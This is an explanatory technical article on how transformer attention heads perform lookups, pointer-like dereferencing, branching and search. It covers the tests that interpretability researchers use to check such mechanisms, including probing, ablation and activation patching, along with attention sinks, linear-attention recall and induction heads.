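# How transformers look things up, branch and search: mechanisms and evidence

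## Transformers, lookup, branching and search: the terms and the tests

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments and predicts the fragment that comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the layout of such a network and the way it trains, but training itself sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the resulting procedures from the weights and from the network's internal activity. Much of its work on transformers concerns operations that a programmer takes for granted, such as following a reference or choosing between two instructions. A very short program contains both:

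```
b = 8
q = b
if q > 5: print q
```

An ordinary computer keeps the 8 in a memory cell, uses the name b as the cell's address, compares the value with 5, and skips the print instruction if the comparison fails. A transformer has no cells with addresses and no instruction for skipping. To produce the right output, it needs other ways to find the value that belongs to a name (a lookup), follow q to b and b to 8 (a chain of references), and make the output depend on the comparison (a branch).

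Training can teach at least a small network to perform lookups and follow chains of them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 17-line programs of assignments, with no branches, in which the answer lay up to four assignments away from the question. The network answered over 99.9% of unseen programs correctly. But a correct answer is weak evidence of the method used. On the program above, a network that copied the first number in the text would also print 8. Researchers have to experiment on the inside of the network to tell such a shortcut from real dereferencing.

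### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols; "b", "=" and "8" would each be one. For every token position the network keeps a vector, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back, so that after any layer the vector equals the original token representation plus everything that earlier layers have written. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with the normalisation steps left out:

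h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer writes its negative, which is why people compare the stream to memory. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head works in perhaps 64 or 128, so different heads can use different parts of the stream without interfering with one another.

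Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head has four learned matrices, here Q, K, V and O. From the residual vector x at each position it computes a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. It then scores every pair of positions by how well the query at one matches the key at the other, turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and adds to position i the weighted sum

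Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OVxⱼ

In an attention head, only Q and K affect where a position attends, and only O and V affect what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyse the head as two circuits, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

Elhage and colleagues note an odd consequence of this separation. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". The words "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends to "keep", and what it copies from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay".

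The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, comes after attention and applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. According to Barez and colleagues, it usually transforms features and retrieves stored facts. In the small program, it would be well suited to a comparison such as "is this number over 5?"

Two constraints limit what these parts can do together. The first is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. When the network processes the token "8", nothing at that position can reflect the later line q = b, so any link from q to the 8 has to form at or after that line, by attending to earlier positions. The second is fixed depth. One forward pass, meaning one run of the network from the input to a prediction of the next token, goes through every layer once, whether the program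 has two lines or two hundred. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an Alignment Forum essay, calls this a hard cap on the number of serial steps behind a prediction. It adds that layers do not share weights, so if a procedure needs the same subroutine five times in a row, training has to build it separately in five places.

Chain of thought lets a model get around the limit on what it can compute in one forward pass. The model writes intermediate steps as tokens, for instance "q is 8", and later forward passes take those tokens as input. Each written token adds another pass through all the layers. A search that a model writes out step by step therefore doesn't show that it could have done the same search without writing the steps.

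### What the terms mean

*Lookup* means fetching an item from the text by a property that identifies it. Attention heads can look up an item by content, such as whatever follows "b =", or by position, such as the token three places back.

A *pointer* adds indirection. After the line q = b, a network might store at q either the number 8 or only a tag that matches a tag on b's line. In the second case, the tag on b's line is the address, the tag at q is the pointer, and the 8 is the payload. Dereferencing the pointer means matching the tags and fetching the 8. Each step along a chain is a hop, so getting from q to 8 takes two hops. Both arrangements give the same output on this program, so only an experiment that separates the tag from the payload can distinguish them.

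*Conditional computation*, in the loose sense, means that an intermediate result decides which operation produces the output. Even a tiny network can do this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes two positive numbers, x and y, and outputs half the sum of three units. The first unit holds x − y, or zero if that is negative; the second holds y − x, or zero if that is negative; the third holds x + y. For 8 and 5, the units hold 3, 0 and 13, and the output is 8. For 2 and 5, they hold 0, 3 and 7, and the output is 5. The network always returns the larger number, and the rule "if x is at least y return x, otherwise return y" faithfully summarizes its causal structure, even though the network computes all three units for every input.

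In the strict sense, conditional computation also requires the network to skip the unused operation, as a computer skips a print statement when its condition is false. A standard transformer runs every head and every feed-forward block on every token, so within one forward pass it can branch only in the loose sense. Mixture-of-experts models do skip work, because they send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, but the choice of blocks need not match any branch a programmer would recognise.

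The small program involves search only when we reverse the question and ask which digit b must hold for the program to print anything. *Run-time search* generates and compares candidates while the network processes the input. It would try 0, reject it, try 1, and so on until it reached 6. *Amortised search* does this work during training. After thousands of such questions, a network may map the threshold 5 straight to the answer 6, with no candidates in between. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) describe amortised inference, the more general idea, as compressing frequently used inference routines into a parametric function. In a transformer, this means compressing them into the weights.

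The distinction between the two is less clear than the example suggests. NicholasKees and janus point out that people usually search over constraints, or over a compressed description of the problem, rather than listing complete solutions. A chess player, for example, looks for threats to deal with before looking for whole lines of play. A network that did the same would be searching at run time without ever representing a candidate solution in a form that experimenters had thought to look for.

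### How researchers test for a mechanism

The easiest test to run is probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations, such as the value of q from the residual vector at the token "q". High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded there, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also be detecting a correlate of the property. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that predict "king safety" from the activations of the chess program AlphaZero, and note that such a probe might be tracking the number of pieces on the board. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues recommend is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. If it does nearly as well, the probe is learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the activations. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the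 probe may be too weak.

In ablation, researchers disrupt part of a network and observe what stops working. They set a head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, add noise to it, or replace it with the head's output on another input. If the network then stops printing 8, the behaviour depended on the head, at least on the inputs tested. Geiger and colleagues stress that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. If the network still prints 8, a redundant pathway may have carried the same information.

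An *interchange intervention* is more informative because it tests a specific prediction. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves an activation. Then the researcher runs it on another input, the base, replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. Many papers call this activation patching, though some also use that name for ablations.

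Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes whether q is over 5 and stores only the yes-or-no result in the residual stream at the colon. If we copy the colon's activation from a run with b = 3, where the result is "no", into a run with b = 8, the network should print nothing. But it should also print nothing if the colon stores the number 3 itself and everything downstream uses that number, so this swap can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Copying the colon's activation from the b = 8 run into the b = 3 run can. If the activation carries only the result, the network should print 3, which it would never do in normal operation. If it carries the number, the network should print 8.

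Geiger and colleagues define *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output. This proportion depends a lot on which swaps are chosen. If b is a single digit, there are 100 pairs of base and source. The two hypotheses agree on the 60 pairs in which the source value is 5 or less, because both predict silence, and on the four in which base and source are the same number above 5. A network that used only the rival mechanism would therefore score 64% for the wrong hypothesis.

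In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, one program contained the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q and then asked for z. They replaced the 8 with a different number in the source program and patched the residual stream one position and one layer at a time. The output shifted towards the new number when they patched the right-hand sides of those three assignments, the queried variable, or the colon after it. This traces the value's route through the network but doesn't yet show what determines that route, because the swap changed only the number and not the variable names.

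*Path patching* intervenes on a connection rather than a whole component. It replaces only what one component sends to another and can hold other routes fixed. In the small program, the 8 might reach the end of the text through q's line or directly from b's line, and patching one connection at a time would distinguish these routes. The drawback is that a large model has an enormous number of connections.

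The interchange method is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. A hypothesised algorithm has variables (the value of b, the value of q, the verdict), and the researcher proposes a map from the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the matching activations always have matching effects. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the abstraction is exact at 100% interchange intervention accuracy and approximate below that, to the degree the score indicates. Since a variable rarely corresponds to its own separate set of neurons, researchers often learn a rotation of the activation space first and then swap coordinates in the rotated space.

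That learned map is the weak point. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. It also reports 100% accuracy for language models with random, untrained weights on a standard test in which a model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. An untrained model cannot do this task, so the fit came from the map. The proof does not cover linear maps such as rotations, but relying on them assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. In the same experiments, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, so a high score with a simple map is still some evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

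The swap that should make the network print 3 has another problem. No ordinary run combines q = 3 with the verdict "yes", so the intervention puts the network into a state that training never prepared it for. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide variety of patching methods often push activations outside the network's natural range. Its constructed examples show that these activations can switch on hidden pathways and still produce the output that the hypothesis predicted. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and other researchers then questioned how common that is in practice.

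No single test is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to form the hypothesis. Few published mechanisms meet all four criteria. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, so other mechanisms could account for the rest.

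### The claims at issue

One claim is that attention acts like a pointer operation. A test of this should swap the tag and leave the payload where it was. If the claim is right, the network should then fetch whatever is at the new address. A broader claim is that transformers branch between operations and compose them, passing the result of one to the next. To show branching, an experiment has to change the choice of operation while leaving the operands alone, as in the swap at the colon. To show composition, it has to change an intermediate result and find that the next operation uses the changed value.

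The most ambitious claim is that transformers do all this with amortised search, where training has made it possible to produce an answer without representing candidates inside the network. This claim is also the hardest to test, because part of the evidence for it is a failure to find candidates. That failure supports the claim only to the extent that the method could have detected them.

Different kinds of evidence can support any of these claims. Hand-written weights that run the small program show that the architecture can express it. A small network that learns to run such programs shows what training finds when the data require it. Neither shows what a large language model, trained mostly on ordinary text, does when given b and q.

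## How one attention head looks something up by content

Suppose a program contains the lines a = 3, b = 8 and c = 5, and the model must then give the value of b. One attention head can fetch the 8 if earlier layers have marked each number with its variable name, so that the residual stream vector at the 8 contains both the number and the name b. (Induction heads, the subject of the next section, rely on an earlier head for this kind of marking.) The head then works in four steps.

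1. It multiplies the vector at the final b by the matrix Q. The result is the query, which here amounts to "a value named b".
2. It multiplies the vector at every position so far by K to get the keys, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. Say the three numbers score 2, 7 and 2, and ignore the other tokens.
3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since e⁷ is about 148 times e², the 8 gets a weight of 98.7% and the other two numbers get about 0.7% each.
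4. V and O turn the vector at each position into the content to be copied. The head adds these up in proportion to the weights and writes the sum to the residual stream at the final b.

The head's output is mostly the vector for 8, with small amounts of the vectors for 3 and 5 mixed in. K can extract the name while V extracts the number, so the head can search by name and return the corresponding number.

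### When an average behaves like a lookup

The output is always an average, so whether it amounts to a lookup depends on how far the right key's score exceeds the others. Let the right key score s and let each of n−1 rivals score s−g, where g is the gap. The weight on the right key is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + (n−1)eˢ⁻ᵍ) = 1 / (1 + (n−1)e⁻ᵍ)

Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(n−1) + ln(w / (1−w))

For a weight of 99%, the second term is about 4.6, so the head needs a gap of about 11.5 with 1,000 keys and 18.4 with a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of keys adds only 2.3 to the required gap, but a trained network can't keep widening its gap to match.

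Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a head can't stay focused on one token as the input grows. Because the model's weights are fixed and its vocabulary is finite, the difference between the highest and lowest score is limited, so the attention weight on every token shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer. They also trained one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the maximum at that size, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

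How soon this matters in practice depends on the scores real heads produce. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest score in every head of two Google models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. By the formula above, a head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most 7% of its weight on one token out of 4,000. The head with the widest spread in Gemma 2B could put more than 99% on one token at that length, but only about 72% with a million tokens. Sharp lookup over thousands of tokens is therefore possible in these models, but only for a minority of heads.

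One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input length n. In a simplified model, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that the critical factor is log n. A much smaller factor makes all tokens collapse towards the same direction, and a much larger one stops attention from mixing information between tokens. They offer this to justify the scaling in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many other keys score close to the maximum, which would explain why earlier proposals ranged from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Another remedy is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*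 (2025) analyses the function α-entmax, which can give low-scoring keys a weight of exactly zero, and proves that the score gap it needs doesn't depend on length.

### Rivals and filler

The derivation assumes that all n−1 rivals have the same score. In ordinary text, most tokens are unrelated to the query and score far below the right key, but a few may score nearly as high. These few reduce the weight on the right key much more than the others do. Even in a short text, a single rival that scores the same as the right key halves that key's weight.

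Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of text length from that of competing sentences. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral material or more sentences in the same format. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96 to 100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences in the same positions, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models from four families scored 97 to 100% without such a sentence and 25 to 52% with at least one. Sentences about other nouns reduced accuracy only a little.

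Part of that drop reflects the question rather than the lookup, since a text with two codes for the river has no single right answer. Still, matching by content predicts such a drop. Liu also took the eight heads that attended most to the original sentence when it stood alone, and measured how much of their attention remained on it. The remaining attention explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the models' loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the loss stayed near zero until this attention fell to about 35%, so a model may retrieve an item correctly with far less than 99% of a head's attention. To keep 35% against 32,000 equally poor matches, the item's score must exceed theirs by just under 10. Liu didn't intervene on the attention, so these results are correlations, and they come from one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

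If distractors' scores vary at random, the highest of them also tends to rise as their number grows. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, assume normally distributed scores and show that the right key's margin must grow at least as fast as the square root of log N, where N is the number of distractors that can compete, not the number of tokens in the text. Their bound considers only the strongest distractor, and the combined weight of all the others still requires the logarithmic gap.

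### Hash tables, pointers and associative memory

An attention head compares its query with every key, so its work grows with the length of the text. It gives some weight to keys that partly match, and it always returns something, even when no key matches well. A hash table, the standard lookup structure in programming, instead computes a storage location from the key and goes straight there, so lookup time hardly depends on how many entries the table holds. The key must match exactly, and if it is missing, the table reports that it was not found.

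A memory pointer is an arbitrary number unrelated to what is stored there. The blog post *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* describes a head as a pointer in a looser sense, in which the query describes the position to find and each key describes its own position. Training determines both, so a key could be an arbitrary tag, as in a computer, or a description of the content, such as "a river's code". The attention formula is the same either way.

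Associative memory is the closest relative. A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores a set of patterns and, when started from a damaged one, settles on the stored pattern most like it. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the design to continuous vectors. With the stored patterns as the columns of a matrix X and the current state ξ, their update rule is

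ξ(new) = X · softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The Hopfield update is the same as attention, except for a final multiplication by V, if the stored patterns are the keys, the state is the query and β is one over the square root of the key dimension. That multiplication lets a head match on a name and return a number, whereas a Hopfield network returns the pattern it matched.

Because of this correspondence, some theorems about the network also apply to attention. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as the gap between its dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other pattern. A single update retrieves a well-separated pattern, which matters because a transformer layer runs only once. The error is bounded by an expression containing (N−1)e^(−β·separation), the same factor as in the derivation above. The number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially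 with the dimension, but in one of their worked settings, with 20 dimensions, the guarantee covers only about seven patterns. Trained keys aren't random, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many facts a given head can keep apart.

If several patterns lie close together and far from the rest, the network settles on a state near their average. If none stands out, it settles near the average of all the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the attention in each head of BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. Most heads averaged over some group of tokens, and only some behaved at all like a lookup. Many heads in the lower layers averaged over more than half of the text, while others, mostly in the middle layers, concentrated on a small fraction of it.

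Unlike a computer, a transformer also can't overwrite what it stored at earlier positions. If the program above later set b = 3, a computer would replace the 8. An attention head writes only to the position it is working for, so the vectors at the earlier line stay the same and both values remain available to later queries. The head favors the newer value only if something besides the name, such as its position, raises its score. Liu cites earlier work in which accuracy fell steadily towards zero as updates to the same key accumulated. The causal mask also prevents a head from reading later positions.

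Position can also serve as the key. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in one-layer models whose attention was strongly biased toward a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. In the type of position code they used, moving a fixed number of places along the text rotates the position vector. The QK circuit can apply that rotation to match each position with the one a fixed distance before it, regardless of which tokens are there.

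### When nothing matches

Softmax weights must add up to one, even when no key fits the query. In that case, many heads attend to the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, goes to that marker.

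One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-sequence marker otherwise. Of the value vectors compared, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. When the head attends to the marker, it therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are also unusually short, and that they attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. This attention sink acts as a threshold that a real match must outscore to have much effect.

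*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable for some tasks. In the task it analyzes, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer softmax model put weight on ordinary tokens while outputting zero, it would have to shrink their values to almost nothing, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. A single-layer model that solves the task accurately must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a head whose weights don't have to add up to one, and it solves the task with no attention on the first token.

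Changes to softmax in trained models also support this. One variant adds 1 to the denominator, which has the same effect as adding a key that always scores zero and has nothing to copy. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this variant cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. However, an explicit null option doesn't always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that several heads kept using the first token after the developers gave each head a learned sink.

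Besides avoiding useless updates, sinks may stop deep models from mixing tokens together until their vectors become indistinguishable, according to Barbero and colleagues. They found that changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when they had removed the beginning marker.

Not every attention sink means "no result". *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers that look the same on an attention map. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero made little difference. Others had values of normal length and sent the same information to many positions, so removing their contribution changed the model's representations. The experiments don't show whether large language models also have the second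 kind. Even when a sink does mean "no result", the head only leaves the residual stream unchanged, which doesn't signal to later layers that the key was missing. That signal requires a separate test, like those people have built into hand-written transformers.

### Memories of fixed size

A transformer can look back at any earlier token because it keeps the keys and values of all of them, at a cost in memory that grows with the text. Recurrent models compress the past into a state of fixed size. Linear attention, one of the simplest versions, drops the exponential and adds each key-value pair to a single matrix S. A query q then retrieves

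Sᵀq = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ

A key that matches half as well as the right one now contributes half as much, whereas softmax could reduce its contribution to almost nothing. However, some variants can overwrite stored information, which a transformer can't do. The *delta rule* changes what the state returns for a key when that key comes up again.

Associative recall is the standard test of the difference between attention and models with a fixed state. The model reads a list of pairs, then sees one of the keys and must produce its partner. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) introduced a version with many queries per text and reported that fixed-state models did worse than attention. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) found a similar gap in copying. The obvious explanation was that the fixed state was too small.

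*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) shows that state size only partly explains how much linear models recall. Softmax attention solved every setting tested, while the number of pairs that linear models could recall grew in proportion to the size of the state, at roughly one pair for every 32 numbers. At that rate, one layer of a modest language model should hold thousands of pairs. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained such a layer directly on the task, it recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs with the delta rule and 3,018 with plain linear attention.

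Ordinary training on text didn't bring out this capacity. A language model with the delta rule copied a passage of 2,048 tokens with 56% accuracy, against 95.4% for the softmax model. After training on copying, the delta-rule model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, but its predictions got much worse when there was no passage to copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample were rare continuations that the model could have looked up earlier in the text. When they repeated sentences in the training data and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, linear models matched an ordinary softmax model on distant recall of this kind, but became slightly worse at general language modelling.

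Results at small scale depend a good deal on the setup. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also found that recall was near-perfect with softmax attention and improved steadily with state size in gated linear attention, which can discard stored information. But plain linear attention did badly there with as few as 16 pairs, although it was among the best linear variants in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests.

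Many recent models are hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested which part looks things up in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a small dictionary, then erased either attention's stored keys and values or the recurrent state. On two retrieval tasks, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy with only the keys and values, and none of it with only the recurrent state. The ability to answer in a requested language showed the opposite pattern.

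Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, so they also combined attention's memory from one text with the recurrent state from another. The two texts had different dictionary values and requested different languages. In at least 99% of cases, the answer combined the value from the first text with the language from the second. Recurrent layers can learn to recall thousands of pairs, so this division of labour probably arises in training when attention is available, rather than from a limit of recurrence.

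There are also theoretical reasons to combine recurrent layers with attention. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) defines a recall task on which a purely recurrent model needs a state that grows with the number of possible words, and a pure transformer needs a working memory that grows with the text. It constructs a hybrid that solves the task and whose parameter count grows only with the logarithm of the task's size.

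### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Where a head attends doesn't reliably show what it looks up, partly because a head can put most of its weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it, as happens with sinks. Each position contributes its weight times its value vector, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

Conversely, a lookup can work even when the attention map barely shows it, as a small experiment in *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* shows. A transformer reads a row of memory bits and then an address, and must output the bit at that address. One layer can't do this, because the address bits are spread over several positions and the query at the last position reflects only the last token. With two layers, the first gathers the address and the second fetches the bit. At small memory sizes, the attention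 map shows the head attending almost entirely to the right cell. With a larger memory, the two-layer model got stuck, and neither widening the network nor training longer helped, but adding a third layer solved the task.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, the follow-up post, reports that in the deeper model, attention from the last position hardly concentrated on the addressed cell for most addresses. Yet when the bit in that cell was flipped, the output changed to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time. This shows that the model computes the right function, but not how it does so.

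Activation patching gave a better answer. The author flipped the addressed bit, then restored the original residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. The places where this brought back the original answer showed the bit's path from its cell towards the output position over several layers. Attention from the last position can miss such a path because, after the first layer, the vector at a position can hold information from any earlier token, so the bit may already have moved. The same experiments ruled out the idea that one particular layer refines a lookup begun earlier, and the idea that each head handles a different share of the addresses.

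## How attention heads combine to find and copy earlier text

An attention head that finds earlier text by a label can use labels added by an earlier head. The best-understood example is the *induction head*, which continues repeated patterns. When a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time the model reaches "Mrs".

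Two heads in different layers do the work. If each word is one token, the steps are:

1. At "Dursley", a *previous-token head* attends one place back and writes a tag to the residual stream, equivalent to "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, turns the current token into a query for that tag. The key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head's OV circuit ignores the tag and copies the word "Dursley", which raises its probability as the next token.

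| Part of the induction head | Position it reads | What it finds there | What put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | second "Mrs" | "Mrs" | the token itself |
| Key | "Dursley" | "preceded by Mrs" | the previous-token head |
| Value | "Dursley" | "Dursley" | the token itself |

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head feeds the keys of another. In Q-composition it feeds the queries, and in V-composition the values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it copies. A standard one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because the key at "Dursley" would reflect only that word and its position. Some induction heads match on more than one preceding token. *Selective induction heads* use the context to determine how far back to look, which is a case of choosing between operations.

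*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of another route in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. The second "Mrs" therefore holds something close to a programmer's pointer, a location on which the model does arithmetic. This route works only in models that add position codes to the residual stream. *Lookback*, a mechanism in larger models, also relies on copied tags.

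### The evidence from small models and from training

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 by analysing the weights of a two-layer transformer with no feed-forward blocks. The induction heads' keys were computed mainly from the output of one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. As a harder test, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When there was no earlier match, they attended to the first token in the sequence.

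Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by this behaviour, as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability. They followed 34 models through training and measured *in-context learning* as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would predict "Dursley".

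Because the timing might reflect a common cause, they also changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α during training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A head with blended keys no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, the jump also appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence from the same ablations only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks, and they ran no ablations on their largest models. They also offered an alternative explanation, that models learn to compose heads in general at this point and induction is only one of the results.

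Later work on small models helps explain the abruptness. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied a transformer that learned to predict sequences in which each state depends on the one before. Two parameters dominated the transition: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer uses the first layer's output. Neither helps much without the other, which would produce a long wait and then a fast rise. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the first-layer heads' direct route to the output of a trained model lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so whatever those heads contributed must have gone through the second layer.

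*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traced the circuit in a language model with feed-forward blocks. The keys again came through previous-token heads, and removing two of these lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The queries came through the first feed-forward block and a first-layer head that attends to its own position. After 10 million words of training, the original model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45% lower than that of a model that started untrained, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower. Transplanting the whole circuit into an untrained model gave it about 80% of the original model's advantage after 30 million words.

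Training doesn't always produce heads that use the output of earlier heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models to name whichever of two people a sentence had mentioned only once. GPT-2 does this with several stages of heads, but the tiny models needed only two heads in a single layer. The task had only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch included all of them, so the result provides little evidence about unseen text.

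### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, partly because some of these heads match loosely as well as exactly. In a 40-layer model, one head that passed the random-token test also worked on a sentence given in English, French and German, where it attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another head was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that even the basic two-layer circuit can match loosely. With very large attention scores, the circuit counts only exact matches of a given length. With smaller scores, it also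 blends in what followed shorter matches.

In-context learning also commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small", a word it can't copy from the text. *Function vector heads* are heads whose output encodes the task. When researchers add that output to a run without useful examples, the model often performs the task.

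Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score hardly overlapped, but function vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, which had confounded earlier ablations. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much few-shot accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference became less clear as size increased. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy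 and the ability Olsson and colleagues measured.

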